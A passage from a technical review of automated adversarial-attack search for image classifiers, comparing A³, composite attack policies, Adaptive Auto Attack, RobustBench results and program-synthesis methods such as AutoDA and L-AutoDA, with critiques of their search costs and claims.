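Every stage costs half as much as the one before, which gives a simple bound on the search time. Let $T_c$ be the time limit per image and attack, $m = 3$ the length of the sequence, $n = 100$ the first sample and $k = 64$ the number of trials. Then

$$T_{\text{search}} \le m\,n\,k\,T_c\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots\right) = 2\,m\,n\,k\,T_c = 38{,}400\,T_c .$$

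Running the finished sequence on all $N = 10{,}000$ test images is allowed to take up to $m N T_c = 30{,}000\,T_c$. The search limit of $38{,}400\,T_c$ is 1.28 times that. Yao and colleagues round 38,400 up to 40,000 and report that the search takes at most 4/3 of the permitted attack time. With only three stages, the true maximum search time is $33{,}600\,T_c$, or 1.12 times the permitted attack time. Neither figure includes the time spent choosing the surrogate, which they treat as negligible.

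Attacks usually finish well before the limit, so the bound is easy to misread. With a half-second limit on Mądry and colleagues' model, the permitted attack time is 250 minutes. The search took 88 minutes, well within the bound, but the attack it found ran in only 20 minutes. In the 24 main experiments, the search took 1.6 to 21 times as long as the resulting attack.

Yao and colleagues write that on 14 defences A³'s attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack or slightly stronger, and typically twice as fast. The speed comparison leaves out the time A³ spends searching for an attack. On Mądry and colleagues' model, AutoAttack took 25 minutes, while A³'s search and attack together took 108. The shorter running time is therefore useful only to someone who will run the same attack many times.

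Yao and colleagues also contradict themselves about the reason for the speed. They attribute it to A³ optimising for running time, but elsewhere they say the search does not model running time, and list this as a limitation. The score supports the second statement. It contains no term for time, so A³ does not favour faster attacks among those that stay within the limit.

### Is a greedy sequence good enough?

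A³ builds its sequence greedily, adding whichever attack does best on the images still unbroken. This can miss a better combination. Suppose attack A breaks 60 of 100 images, B breaks 50, and C breaks the other 50. Half of A's 60 are also broken by B, and the other half by C. The greedy search picks A first, and adding B or C brings the total to 80, while B and C together would have broken all 100.

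If each round finds the best available attack, the greedy sequence breaks at most about 30% fewer images than the best sequence of three attacks. Let $K$ be the number of images that the best sequence would break. If the greedy sequence has broken fewer than $K$ so far, at least one of the three attacks in the best sequence must break enough new images to close a third or more of the shortfall, so the best available attack does too. After three rounds, the shortfall is at most $(2/3)^3$ of $K$. The guarantee is weaker in practice, because a search with 64 trials may not find the best attack in each round.

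A longer sequence of attacks can lower robust accuracy considerably. On Stutz and colleagues' detector defence, using eight attacks instead of three lowered it from 39.54% to 26.87%. A³ fixes the sequence length in advance and does not test whether another attack would help.

### Testing the search

To find out how much TPE contributes, Yao and colleagues compared it with random search on nine defences. They gave each method 100 trials on 100 images and repeated the experiment five times. On average, the best attack from TPE scored 1.3 points higher than the best from random search. The largest gap was 8.0 points, on a model that combined thermometer encoding, JPEG compression, random rotation and a reverse sigmoid.

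Random search is therefore a reasonable alternative on most models. It is simpler, and its trials can all run at the same time because none depends on an earlier one. The small average gap also suggests that A³'s strength comes more from the contents of its library than from its search method.

Two further tests used eight of the nine defences. One, described earlier, made the search space four times as large by adding useless attacks and loss functions, and the results barely changed. In the other, Yao and colleagues halved the computation needed for the search by cutting the initial sample from 100 images to 50, and average robust accuracy rose from 9.96% to 10.12%. They attribute the small declines in attack strength to redundancy, since one strong attack in a sequence of three is often enough.

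Even these small differences may be partly chance. Yao and colleagues list three complete runs with the standard settings, which average 10.08%, 10.04% and 9.96% on the same eight defences. The comparison used the lowest as its baseline. Compared with either of the other two, halving the sample worsened the result by less than 0.1 points.

AutoAttack averaged 12.87% on these defences, so A³ still found stronger attacks overall in both tests. Most of A³'s lead comes from two of the eight defences, k-winners-take-all and one that randomly transforms its inputs.

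### Starting each attack from the last one's output

In A³, a failed attack contributes nothing to the next one. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, connect attacks differently. Each attack starts from the image that the previous attack produced:

$$x' = A_N\big(\cdots A_2(A_1(x;\,\epsilon_1, t_1);\,\epsilon_2, t_2)\cdots;\,\epsilon_N, t_N\big).$$

Here $A_i$ is a base attack, $\epsilon_i$ is the largest change it may make and $t_i$ is its number of steps. Mao and colleagues call such a chain a policy. An early attack may move the image close to the boundary between two classes without crossing it, which gives the next attack a better starting point. In their introductory example, running FGSM after an attack that rotates and shifts the image produced an error rate 26% higher than using the two attacks separately. They save the output of every step, so an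 image counts as broken if any attack in the chain succeeds.

Changes from successive attacks can add up to more than the overall bound $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 8/255$, one attack might raise a pixel by 6/255 and the next by another 5/255, for a total of 11/255. Mao and colleagues therefore insert a re-projection step between attacks that measures the total change from the original image and clips or rescales it if it exceeds the bound. In this example, the step reduces the pixel's change to 8/255.

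For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the search chooses from six base attacks and an "identity attack" that does nothing, which allows shorter chains. The bound and the number of steps each have eight possible values. A chain of three attacks therefore has

$$(8 \times 8 \times 7)^3 = 448^3 = 89{,}915{,}392$$

possible forms, far more than the "thousands" that Mao and colleagues mention. Many are duplicates, because FGSM always takes one step and the identity attack has no settings. Allowing for this leaves about $(5 \times 64 + 8 + 1)^3$, or 36 million. The space is still narrower than A³'s in one respect, since it has no choice of loss within an attack and no replacements for parts of the model.

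### Searching for strength and speed together

Mao and colleagues want a policy that is fast as well as strong, so the search minimises two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_x \mathbf{1}\big[f(s(x)) \neq y\big] + \alpha \sum_i t_i .$$

The first term counts the images that policy $s$ breaks, and the second adds up the steps of its attacks. The paper gives $\alpha$ as 10e−4, or 0.001. If that value is taken literally, breaking one more image would justify 1,000 more steps, so speed would matter mainly when comparing policies of nearly equal strength.

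The search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. It starts with 20 random policies. In each of 40 generations, it selects good policies, swaps parts between them, randomly changes some attacks and settings, and tests ten new policies, for a total of about 420. For CIFAR-10, the policies were scored on 4,000 training images, and the winner was then tested on the 10,000 test images.

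The winning $\ell_\infty$ policy first runs 50 steps of MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that attacks several wrong classes in turn. It then runs another 25 steps of MultiTargeted and 125 steps of PGD on a margin loss. Mao and colleagues set MultiTargeted to nine classes, so the policy needs $9 \times 50 + 9 \times 25 + 125 = 800$ gradient evaluations per image, which matches the figure they report. The second term of the objective counts only 200 steps, so it understates the computation needed to attack several classes.

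The table compares robust accuracy (in per cent) under different attacks. The "transferred" policy comes from a single search on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and the "direct" policy comes from a search on the model being tested.

| Model | AutoAttack | Transferred policy | Direct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 49.25 | 49.18 | 49.18 |
| CIFAR-10, energy-based | 8.15 | 7.47 | 7.28 |
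| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 40.03 | 38.30 | 38.21 |
| ImageNet, feature denoising | 21.54 | 19.41 | 19.27 |

On the first model, the policy's gain over AutoAttack is seven images out of 10,000. Its main benefit there is speed, because it needs 800 gradient evaluations and AutoAttack needs 4,850. On ImageNet, the transferred policy gained about two percentage points, or 17 to 21 images out of 1,000. Mao and colleagues suggest that larger images and more classes leave more room for improvement.

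The direct searches added at most 0.2 points on any model in the table, so searching again for each model of this kind was hardly worthwhile. Mao and colleagues had in effect found a better fixed attack for these models, but they warn that a policy may not transfer to a different type of defence.

They also searched the same pool for a set of attacks to run separately, and found one that likewise needed 800 gradient evaluations. The first model's measured accuracy was 49.58% under these separate attacks and 49.18% under the chain. Across the seven CIFAR-10 models they tested, the chain lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points more than the separate attacks did. This is the best evidence that passing images from one attack to the next helps, although the two sets of attacks were not identical.

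Mao and colleagues attribute the policy's success to its variety, since it combines a margin-loss attack with attacks based on cross-entropy. But their appendix defines MultiTargeted with margin losses too, so every attack in the winning policy uses some form of margin loss. The change from targeted to untargeted losses may still provide useful variety.

### The search cost behind the faster attack

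The "six times faster" claim compares AutoAttack's 4,850 gradient evaluations per image with the discovered policy's 800, and again leaves out the search, which took three GPU-days. If the 420 policies averaged 800 gradient evaluations on each of 4,000 images, the search used about 1.3 billion. Each full CIFAR-10 test with the discovered policy uses 40.5 million fewer than AutoAttack, so it takes about 33 tests to save as many evaluations as the search used. A policy transferred to other models could easily be used for that many tests, but a policy used on only one model probably would not be.

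Mao and colleagues also compared NSGA-II with three other search methods on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

| Search method | Robust accuracy (%) | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 100 policies | 52.09 | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44 | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02 | 5 GPU-days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18 | 3 GPU-days |

The gap between random search and NSGA-II is 2.9 points, more than twice the average gap between random search and TPE in A³. But NSGA-II tested about four times as many policies. If the eight hours were on one GPU, random search could have tried about 900 policies in three days.

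The random result is also suspiciously weak. MultiTargeted alone, at the full bound with 100 steps, gave 50.12% on this model. About three of the 100 random policies should include MultiTargeted at the full bound with at least 100 steps by chance. Since every intermediate output counts, those policies should do roughly that well, yet the best of the 100 reached only 52.09%. Mao and colleagues do not explain this, so their table is weak evidence against random search.

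### Another method called Adaptive Auto Attack

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* also calls its method A³, but this method runs one kind of attack, PGD with a margin loss, many times instead of searching for a combination of attacks. It uses the results of earlier runs to decide where to start and which images to keep attacking.

Before each run, the method moves the image for a few steps to increase a weighted sum of the logits. The weights are random at first. In tests on 11 defences, the weights that led to successful attacks usually lowered the correct class's logit and raised that of the wrong class, as expected, but a different pattern worked better on some defences. After the first run, the method therefore draws new weights biased towards those that succeeded earlier.

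On one defence, robust accuracy was 42.5% with random starting directions, 40.0% with learned ones and 55.5% when the researchers reversed them. On several conventional adversarially trained models, the choice of direction changed robust accuracy by only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

The method also drops images that look too hard to attack. Before each restart, it ranks the images by loss and drops those with the lowest values. The share it drops grows by ten percentage points at each restart until it reaches 90%, then more slowly to 97%. The number of steps per restart for the remaining images rises from 25 to 50.

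On 47 models, this method measured a robust accuracy about 0.1 points below AutoAttack's on average, using 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. Unlike the speed figures for the other two methods, these cover the whole procedure, because the attack adapts while it runs. On three defences that were harder to attack with ordinary PGD, it used only about 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes.

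Yao and colleagues' tool instead concentrates each new round of its search on the difficult images that earlier attacks failed to break. Dropping such images makes sense if every later attack will be of the same kind, because an image whose loss is still low after many steps will probably survive more of them. Dropping them is riskier when gradients are misleading, because a low loss may then mean only that this attack is unsuitable, and the test will count an image as robust that Square Attack might have broken.

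### When to use each kind of chain

Independent attacks, each starting from the original image, suit a defence whose weakness is unknown. If gradients are misleading, PGD may produce an image that is a worse starting point than the original, so a gradient-free attack should start from the original instead. Independent attacks also suit minimum-distance methods such as DeepFool, which measure distance from the original image.

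Chaining attacks is also a simple way to save time when one attack is much faster than another. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), which targets models that classify rows of tabular data, runs a fast gradient attack first, then a slower search-based attack only on the inputs the first failed to break. Its designers chose this pair after checking which inputs each of three candidate attacks could break. Adding the third would have broken a few more inputs but required a lot more computation.

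For example, suppose a fast attack takes one second per input and breaks 80% of inputs, while a slow one takes 50 seconds per input. Running the fast attack first and the slow one only on the remaining inputs takes $1 + 0.2 \times 50 = 11$ seconds per input on average. Starting with the slow attack takes at least 50 seconds.

Passing the altered image from one attack to the next suits models with informative gradients, such as adversarially trained ones, where a failed attack has often still made progress. It can also help when the attacks change different aspects of an image. Mao and colleagues tested this on two defences built to tell birds from bicycles when there is no fixed bound on how much an attack can change the image. Both classified nearly 100% of images correctly when fog, blur, rotation or a gradient-free attack was applied alone. A chain found by search, which applied fog twice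 and then the gradient-free attack, reduced accuracy to around zero.

No single attack could have produced those images, because none makes all the changes. But with no limit on the total change, each step also makes the images harder for people to recognise, and the test is valid only if people still can. Mao and colleagues judged that they could, and printed examples for readers to check.

A weak attack can be the best first step when the goal is to fool a different model. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues searched for policies whose adversarial examples would transfer from networks the attacker could inspect to networks they could not. All six resulting policies began with FGSM, at a quarter to three-eighths of the full bound. The chains outperformed separate attacks by at most 0.6 points, and in one case the chain did slightly worse.

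A tester could use both arrangements by adding a composite policy to A³'s library as a single base attack. Each attack within the policy would pass its output image to the next, but the policy itself would still start from the original image when its turn came in the sequence.

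## How searched attacks compare with fixed test suites and expert attacks

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defences for CIFAR-10, nine at $\epsilon = 4/255$ and 15 at about $8/255$. They added BPDA to AutoAttack so it could run on defences with non-differentiable parts. For defences with random components, they used the version of AutoAttack meant for them. A³ ran with its usual settings, including a sequence of three attacks.

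### Results by type of defence

The table shows the difference between robust accuracy under A³ and under AutoAttack. A negative figure means A³ found a stronger attack.

| Type of defence | Number | Difference (points) | Gains of more than 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading adversarially trained models | 5 | −0.08 to +0.02 | 0 |
| Other training methods and ensembles | 5 | −0.14 to +0.37 | 0 |
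| Obfuscated gradients | 8 | −10.03 to −0.20 | 3 |
| Randomly transformed inputs | 3 | −10.16 to −7.54 | 3 |
| Detectors | 3 | −38.10 to −3.13 | 3 |

The two tools differ by less than 0.1 points on the five leading models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. A³'s own results vary by at least that much between runs. For one model, AutoAttack measured 60.04%, while three runs of A³ gave 60.43%, 60.04% and 60.01%. Yao and colleagues suggest that these models only refine adversarial training and add no new mechanism for an adaptive attack to exploit. They also say that their library is a limitation here, since the attacks they found were all variations of APGD. AutoAttack also relies on APGD, so the tools may agree because both figures are close to the true robust accuracy, or because both tools miss the same adversarial examples.

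A³ did slightly worse than AutoAttack on three defences, by at most 0.37 points, or about 37 images out of 10,000. A³'s library includes all four of AutoAttack's attacks, so a long enough search should at least match AutoAttack, but a sequence of three attacks with 64 trials each is not always enough.

The large gains all came from defences that obscure gradients, act randomly or reject inputs. Sometimes a small change helped. On a detector from 2017, A³ chose an untargeted version of FAB instead of AutoAttack's targeted one, and robust accuracy fell from 6.17% to 3.04%. Yao and colleagues attribute the gains on the three defences that transform inputs randomly to settings that use more computation and a wider choice of losses. For two of these defences, the attack A³ found took 1.8 and 3.3 times as long to run as AutoAttack, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

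Extra running time cannot explain every gain. On five of the nine defences with gains above 3 points, A³'s attack was stronger and faster than AutoAttack. For example, on k-winners-take-all without adversarial training, it reduced robust accuracy to 11.11% in 22 minutes, while AutoAttack took 49 minutes to reduce it to 19.82%.

### The two largest gains

Yao and colleagues summarise their results as ten gains of 3.0 to 50.8 points. The table above leaves out two runs with bigger budgets, so it has only nine gains, the largest of which is 38.1 points.

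The largest gain, 50.8 points, was against confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the detector defence by Stutz and colleagues. It required eight attacks in sequence; with three attacks, the gain was 38.1 points. The next largest, 47.2 points, was against an adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all and required a limit of 30 seconds per image. With the one-second limit that A³ first used on this model, the gain was 1.35 points, so the defence would not have been among the ten.

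AutoAttack did not get a bigger budget in either case, so the two figures combine the benefit of searching with the benefit of more computation. Running AutoAttack with more restarts would have helped to separate these benefits.

### Running time with the search included

All the experiments ran on a single graphics card, so the times can be added up. The table uses the standard settings throughout and leaves out the two larger runs.

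| Type of defence | AutoAttack (hours) | A³'s attacks alone (hours) | A³'s search and attacks (hours) | Search and attacks relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading adversarially trained models | 57.3 | 24.2 | 78.9 | 1.4× |
| Other training methods and ensembles | 20.9 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 2.6× |
| Obfuscated gradients | 20.4 | 9.8 | 58.5 | 2.9× |
| Randomly transformed inputs | 6.5 | 14.2 | 47.9 | 7.4× |
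| Detectors | 3.9 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 4.5× |
| All 24 | 108.9 | 64.8 | 256.5 | 2.4× |

A³'s attacks took about 60% as long to run as AutoAttack, but searching for them took another 192 hours. With the search included, A³ took 1.2 to 22 times as long as AutoAttack on all 24 defences.

The search took about 22 extra hours on the leading adversarially trained models and changed the results by less than 0.1 points, whereas 14 extra hours on the three detectors produced gains of 3 to 38 points. Someone who can already tell that a defence is plain adversarial training therefore has little reason to start with a search.

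The larger runs took much longer than AutoAttack. On the detector defence, searching for eight attacks and running the final attack took 14 hours, compared with 1.7 hours for AutoAttack. On k-winners-take-all with the 30-second limit, the search and final attack took 64 hours, compared with 2.6 hours.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

AutoAttack is a weak baseline for an adaptive attack, so Yao and colleagues also compared A³ with attacks that experts had designed for three particular defences. They chose attacks that were not in A³'s library.

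Confidence-calibrated adversarial training rejects any input on which the classifier is unsure, so an attack must make the classifier both wrong and confident. Stutz and colleagues' own attack uses PGD to maximize the highest probability given to any wrong class. It also backtracks, undoing any step that does not help and trying a shorter one. Robust accuracy was 36.9% under this attack and 31.6% when black-box attacks were added.

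AutoAttack left 77.64%. A likely reason is that its losses do not reward confidence in a wrong class. An attack can raise cross-entropy by moving probability from the correct class to many others, but the classifier then has low confidence in every class, so the detector rejects the image. The DLR loss does not depend on the scale of the logits, so it is largely insensitive to confidence.

One of the attacks that A³ found was APGD with the margin loss on probabilities, $p_{\max} - p_y$. This is close to the experts' objective, because

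$$p_{\max} - p_y \le p_{\max} .$$

If the attack brings the probability margin to 0.9, the classifier must give some wrong class a probability of at least 90%. A logit margin doesn't guarantee this. For example, if one wrong class in a ten-class model has a logit of 2, the correct class has 0 and the other eight have 1.9, the wrong class leads the correct one by 2 but has a probability of only 12%. A detector would probably reject that image. Choosing probabilities over logits, a minor option in A³'s grammar, was enough to recover much of the experts' idea. APGD's automatic step size may also have had some of the same effect as backtracking.

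But this attack came third in the sequence, after two Square Attacks with DLR. Since A³ adds whichever attack does best on the remaining images, the first Square Attack probably broke the most images. Yao and colleagues describe Square Attack as complementing APGD, much as black-box attacks complemented PGD in the experts' evaluation. They do not explain why a loss that ignores the scale of the logits does so well against a confidence threshold.

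With three attacks, A³ left 39.54% robust accuracy, a weaker result than either expert attack. With eight, it left 26.87%, almost five points lower than the experts' best result. So a search can outdo the designers of a defence even without an attack that targets the detector. It is less clear that the search used better attack strategies, because both sides combined several attacks and their budgets were not matched. There is also no evidence that eight attacks are enough, since the last five lowered robust accuracy by another 12.7 points.

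### k-winners-take-all

Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all to 0.16% at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Yao and colleagues describe this attack as NES, which is one of A³'s base attacks. They removed NES from the library to test whether the remaining blocks could replace it. A³ then reduced robust accuracy to 2.31% using three Square Attacks with different losses.

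A simple example shows why both attacks work. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel, falls with a slope of −1 within each interval of length 0.1, and jumps up by 0.2 at the end of each interval. The gradient is −1 wherever it exists, so an attacker who follows it will decrease the pixel. But each time the pixel increases by 0.1, the loss falls by 0.1 and jumps by 0.2, so its overall slope is +1. Averaging gradients over nearby points does not help, because they are all −1. Comparing the losses at 0.2 above and 0.2 below the current pixel value gives a difference of 0.4 over a distance of 0.4, which is the correct slope of +1.

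NES and Square Attack both make such comparisons. Tramèr and colleagues give a formula for their attack that averages gradients, which would fail on the example above, but in their text they describe estimating gradients from differences in the model's output.

The 2.31% result shows that a library with some redundancy can still work without its best block. It is weaker evidence that searching was necessary, because AutoAttack, which also contains Square Attack, had already left only 5.40%. The defence's designers had reported 50.0%, so either tool would have exposed the overestimate.

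Removing NES may also have made less difference than it seems, because A³ limits NES to 4,000 samples and 80 steps and stopped each attack on this model after three seconds. Tramèr and colleagues' attack used two million model evaluations per image.

A second adversarially trained version, tested at $\epsilon = 4/255$, shows how much the time limit matters. The library included NES this time, but A³ gives the worst possible score to any trial that runs out of time. With one second per image, it chose three versions of APGD, which left 63.56% robust accuracy, close to AutoAttack's 64.91%. With 30 seconds, it chose a single NES attack, which left 17.70%. A tester who saw only the first result would have had similar figures from both tools, each at least 45 points too high.

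### A detector with two opposing tests

The third comparison uses a detector that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2019. It accepts an input only if the input passes two tests:

1. Adding random noise barely changes the classifier's prediction.
2. A gradient attack needs only a few steps to change the prediction.

Natural images tend to pass both, because random noise rarely points in the direction an attack would take. Adversarial examples usually fail one of them. If an attack stops as soon as it crosses the boundary between two classes, noise can easily push the image back, so the image fails the first test. Continuing until the classifier is very confident moves the image far from the boundary, which makes it fail the second.

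Tramèr and colleagues looked for a point in between. They first ran 100 steps of PGD to get a confident adversarial example $x'$, then mixed it with the original image:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x .$$

Every mixture respects the bound, because its distance from $x$ is $\alpha$ times that of $x'$. They first tried 1,000 values of $\alpha$, but this sometimes missed the right value and took several minutes per image, because the second test runs its own attack each time. They then switched to a binary search, which should lower $\alpha$ if the mixture is too far from the boundary and raise it if the mixture is too sensitive to noise. (The printed rules appear to reverse these directions.) Ten rounds locate $\alpha$ to within about a thousandth. If an image fails both tests, the attack starts again from a new $x'$.

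This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. Accuracy was 3.07% under A³ and 6.25% under AutoAttack. A³ has no block that mixes two images, and its base attacks ignore the detector. The first attack in A³ was PGD with the true-class loss, which is Yao and colleagues' example of a weak attack that gets past a detector.

The loss alone does not explain the attack's weakness. The list of attacks gives the targeted form on probabilities, which presumably raises the probability $p_t$ of a chosen wrong class $t$. As with the untargeted form, PGD would take the same steps with cross-entropy, apart from rounding. The weakness more likely came from the number of steps or the step size. A run with small steps could end partway to a confident error, roughly where the experts' mixtures end up. But A³ uses one group of settings for all images, while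 the binary search finds a separate $\alpha$ for each, which may be why a few images survived.

### Can adaptation be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues end their paper by predicting that no automated tool "will be able to comprehensively evaluate the robustness of a defense". Yao and colleagues claim to automate only part of the search for an adaptive attack. These statements can both be true, since a tool could automate much of the search without evaluating a defense comprehensively. The remaining dispute is over how much of an expert's attack a library can supply.

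A³'s results do not settle this, because the 24 defences it was tested on include only three of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke: k-winners-take-all, Hu and colleagues' detector and a method for diversifying the members of an ensemble. It is still possible to compare what some of the experts' attacks needed with what A³'s library contains.

ME-Net is a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. When its designers tested it, they averaged over too little of its randomness. Tramèr and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function, averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions, and ran PGD. This cut accuracy from 35% to 15% on the standard version and from 50% to 32% on an adversarially trained one. A³ has all of these parts and allows up to 40 samples per gradient, but its time limit might still have ruled the attack out.

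A³ can reproduce only part of the expert attack on The Odds Are Odd, a detector that checks how the logits change when noise is added. The experts began with logit matching, which A³ also offers. This always fooled the classifier, but the detector caught 17% of the altered images, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. To bring detection down to zero, the experts also matched the logits with the detector's noise present. A³ could not take that step because its attacks do not use the detector.

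A³ cannot express an expert attack on another defence, asymmetrical adversarial training. This defence trains a separate detector for each class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The designers' own attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, which wasted effort because only the predicted class's detector matters. Tramèr and colleagues picked a target class, first made the classifier predict it, and then raised the score of that class's detector alone. This lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. The attack's loss uses the detectors' outputs, which A³'s grammar has no way to refer to.

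These cases support the claim that a tool can automate part of the work. They also suggest that A³ can assemble an attack if the defence fails in a familiar way, but that it cannot write a new objective from the parts of an unfamiliar defence.

Another weakness in the evidence for A³ is that Yao and colleagues chose its building blocks by studying existing adaptive attacks, including those of Tramèr and colleagues, and then tested it largely on defences from the same period. Removing NES for one test partly addressed this. A better test would freeze the library of building blocks, then run A³ on defences published afterwards.

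The dispute has also moved from fixed libraries to language-model agents. Carlini and colleagues, whose team includes two of the people who made the 2020 prediction, have since built a benchmark that measures how often these agents can break published defences.

### What the experts added

Experts could find out why an attack was failing. When Tramèr and colleagues studied Hu and colleagues' detector, they noticed that in the original paper, at one bound, PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and on over 32% with a margin loss. The usual gap is a few points. They read the code and found that its PGD did not take the sign of the gradient. When a classifier is confident, the cross-entropy gradient can be as small as $10^{-5}$, so without the sign the attack barely moves. The detector's second test used the same faulty PGD to count steps. A³ could have found a stronger attack without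 revealing this error, and the designers would not have known that fixing it might improve their defence.

Experts could also decide when a compute-intensive attack was worth running, as they did with k-winners-take-all. A³ learns only from the scores of its trials, and a trial that runs out of time provides no evidence that the attack was promising.

Finally, an expert can give reasons for stopping. After reducing the robust accuracy of the two versions of asymmetrical adversarial training to 11% and 37%, Tramèr and colleagues argued that much lower figures were unlikely. The defence was simple and showed no sign of obfuscated gradients, and doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. A³ stops when it has used up its trials, whether or not robust accuracy is still falling.

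These attackers were unusually skilled, though. The designers of the thirteen defences were also researchers in the field, and almost all of them had tried an adaptive attack that turned out to be too weak. A search that finds most of the available adversarial examples may be an improvement for evaluators like them, even if it falls short of the best human attack.

### How RobustBench handles adaptive attacks

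*RobustBench* deals with the problem by restricting which defences it accepts. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output each time for a given image, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, and that AutoAttack is mostly accurate enough for defences that follow them. The rules exclude many of the defences on which A³ made its largest gains.

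The RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest known robust accuracy, and ranks models by the second figure. Anyone with a stronger attack can submit the result through a form on the project's code page. Croce and colleagues say they welcome adaptive attacks partly to keep new defences from overfitting to AutoAttack. The leaderboard also flags models on which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

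As of April 2026, the main CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench listed 98 defended models, and for 16 of them the best known figure was lower than AutoAttack's. In twelve cases the gap was under 0.4 points. The other four were larger:

| Defence | AutoAttack (%) | Best known (%) | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50 | 7.40 | APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | AutoAttack and examples made on the model it was built from |
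| MeanSparse, smaller model | 72.08 | 68.94 | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, larger model | 75.28 | 73.10 | APGD with BPDA |

These gaps affect the ranking. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. Its larger model would rank first by AutoAttack's figure but ranks second by the adaptive result. The neural ODE defence adds a layer defined by a differential equation to an existing robust model, which has a robust accuracy of 66.56%. AutoAttack's figure for the defence is almost five points higher than that, but the best known figure is more than two points lower.

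The flag for unreliable results appears on k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE, which have the largest gaps, but not on either MeanSparse model. An unflagged model can therefore still be less robust than it looks.

All four stronger attacks use familiar methods: more restarts, a surrogate model, or BPDA. An A³ search might have found some of them, since it already includes APGD with BPDA and might imitate the surrogate by removing the added layer. It could not have used 30 restarts of Square Attack, because it allows at most three.

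### Use by other researchers

There is little evidence so far that others have adopted A³. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which proposes a defence against attackers who can only query a model, mentions A³ as a tool for automating adaptive attacks, but only in a review of earlier work. For three of the five leading models that Yao and colleagues tested, A³'s figures are 0.02 to 0.08 points lower than the best known figures on RobustBench, but the leaderboard does not include A³'s results.

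One RobustBench entry, for MixedNUTS, a defence that mixes an accurate classifier with a robust one, lists "Adaptive AutoAttack" as the source of its 69.71% figure. The entry's note does not identify the tool further. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* uses almost the same name for a different method, so the entry is not good evidence that anyone used the search tool.

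## Attack search by program synthesis and language-model agents

A³ can only combine parts that people have already written, so it cannot, for example, aim an attack at a detector. A search that writes its own code avoids this limit in principle, but almost every program it could write is useless. Early work therefore allowed only a few mathematical operations inside a fixed loop. More recent work uses language models to write the code.

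### AutoDA: random programs inside a fixed loop

Fu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *AutoDA*, searched for decision-based attacks, which see only the label a model outputs and not its scores or gradients. They noticed that two expert attacks of this kind, the Boundary attack and the Evolutionary attack, use nearly the same loop and differ mainly in a few lines of arithmetic. AutoDA therefore fixes the loop and searches for the arithmetic:

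1. Start from an image $x'$ that the model already gets wrong, however different it is from the original image $x$.
2. Call a function, `generate`, that combines $x$, $x'$ and random noise $n$ into a new candidate.
3. Query the model. If the model gets the candidate wrong and the candidate is closer to $x$, it replaces $x'$.
4. Adjust the step size and return to step 2 until the queries run out.

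The attack moves the adversarial image closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. It measures closeness by the $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The step size grows when more than a quarter of recent candidates succeed and shrinks when fewer do.

AutoDA builds `generate` from ten basic operations on numbers and vectors, with no loops. Every program starts with the distance and direction between the original image and the current one already computed, and the remaining operations are random. Two checks then remove most programs without querying a model. A program must use all three inputs, and its output must be closer to the original image than the current image is.

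In 50 runs, AutoDA generated about 125 billion programs. The input check removed 45.5% of them and the distance check 54.5%, which left 0.028%, or about 35 million, to try on a model. The model was a small network that separates two CIFAR-10 classes and processes over 60,000 images a second on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, the 25 billion queries allowed across all the runs would take less than five days. AutoDA tests each remaining program for 100 steps and runs only the best in each batch for the full 10,000, much as A³ narrows its candidates by successive halving.

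The two best programs have only 10 and 13 statements. Fu and colleagues tested them on larger CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and the programs were much stronger than the Boundary attack. On the CIFAR-10 models, they progressed faster than Sign-OPT, a leading expert-designed attack, for about the first 7,000 queries but finished slightly behind it.

An earlier version of the work, *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021), aimed in part to find out how sound the experts' heuristics were. Fu and colleagues conclude that the leading expert attacks are close to optimal within AutoDA's search space, but their results can't show this. The two leading attacks in their tests, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, are outside that space because they estimate a direction from many queries before they move, while AutoDA's loop makes one query per candidate. The Boundary attack is inside the space, and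 AutoDA beat it easily.

The results suggest that AutoDA came close to the best result its own loop allows. The best program from each of the 50 runs reduced the distance to about 1.8% of its starting value, with little variation between runs.

### L-AutoDA: a language model writes the candidates

*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the loop but asks a language model, GPT-3.5, to write `generate`. The model first writes ten versions from scratch. In each later generation, the search shows it pairs of earlier versions and asks for a better combination, and half the time it also asks for a small change. With 20 generations of ten candidates, the search covers about 200 programs, compared with AutoDA's 125 billion. Guo and colleagues estimate that designing an attack this way takes one to two days, compared with one to two months by hand or with program synthesis like AutoDA's.

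The winning function computes a new candidate as

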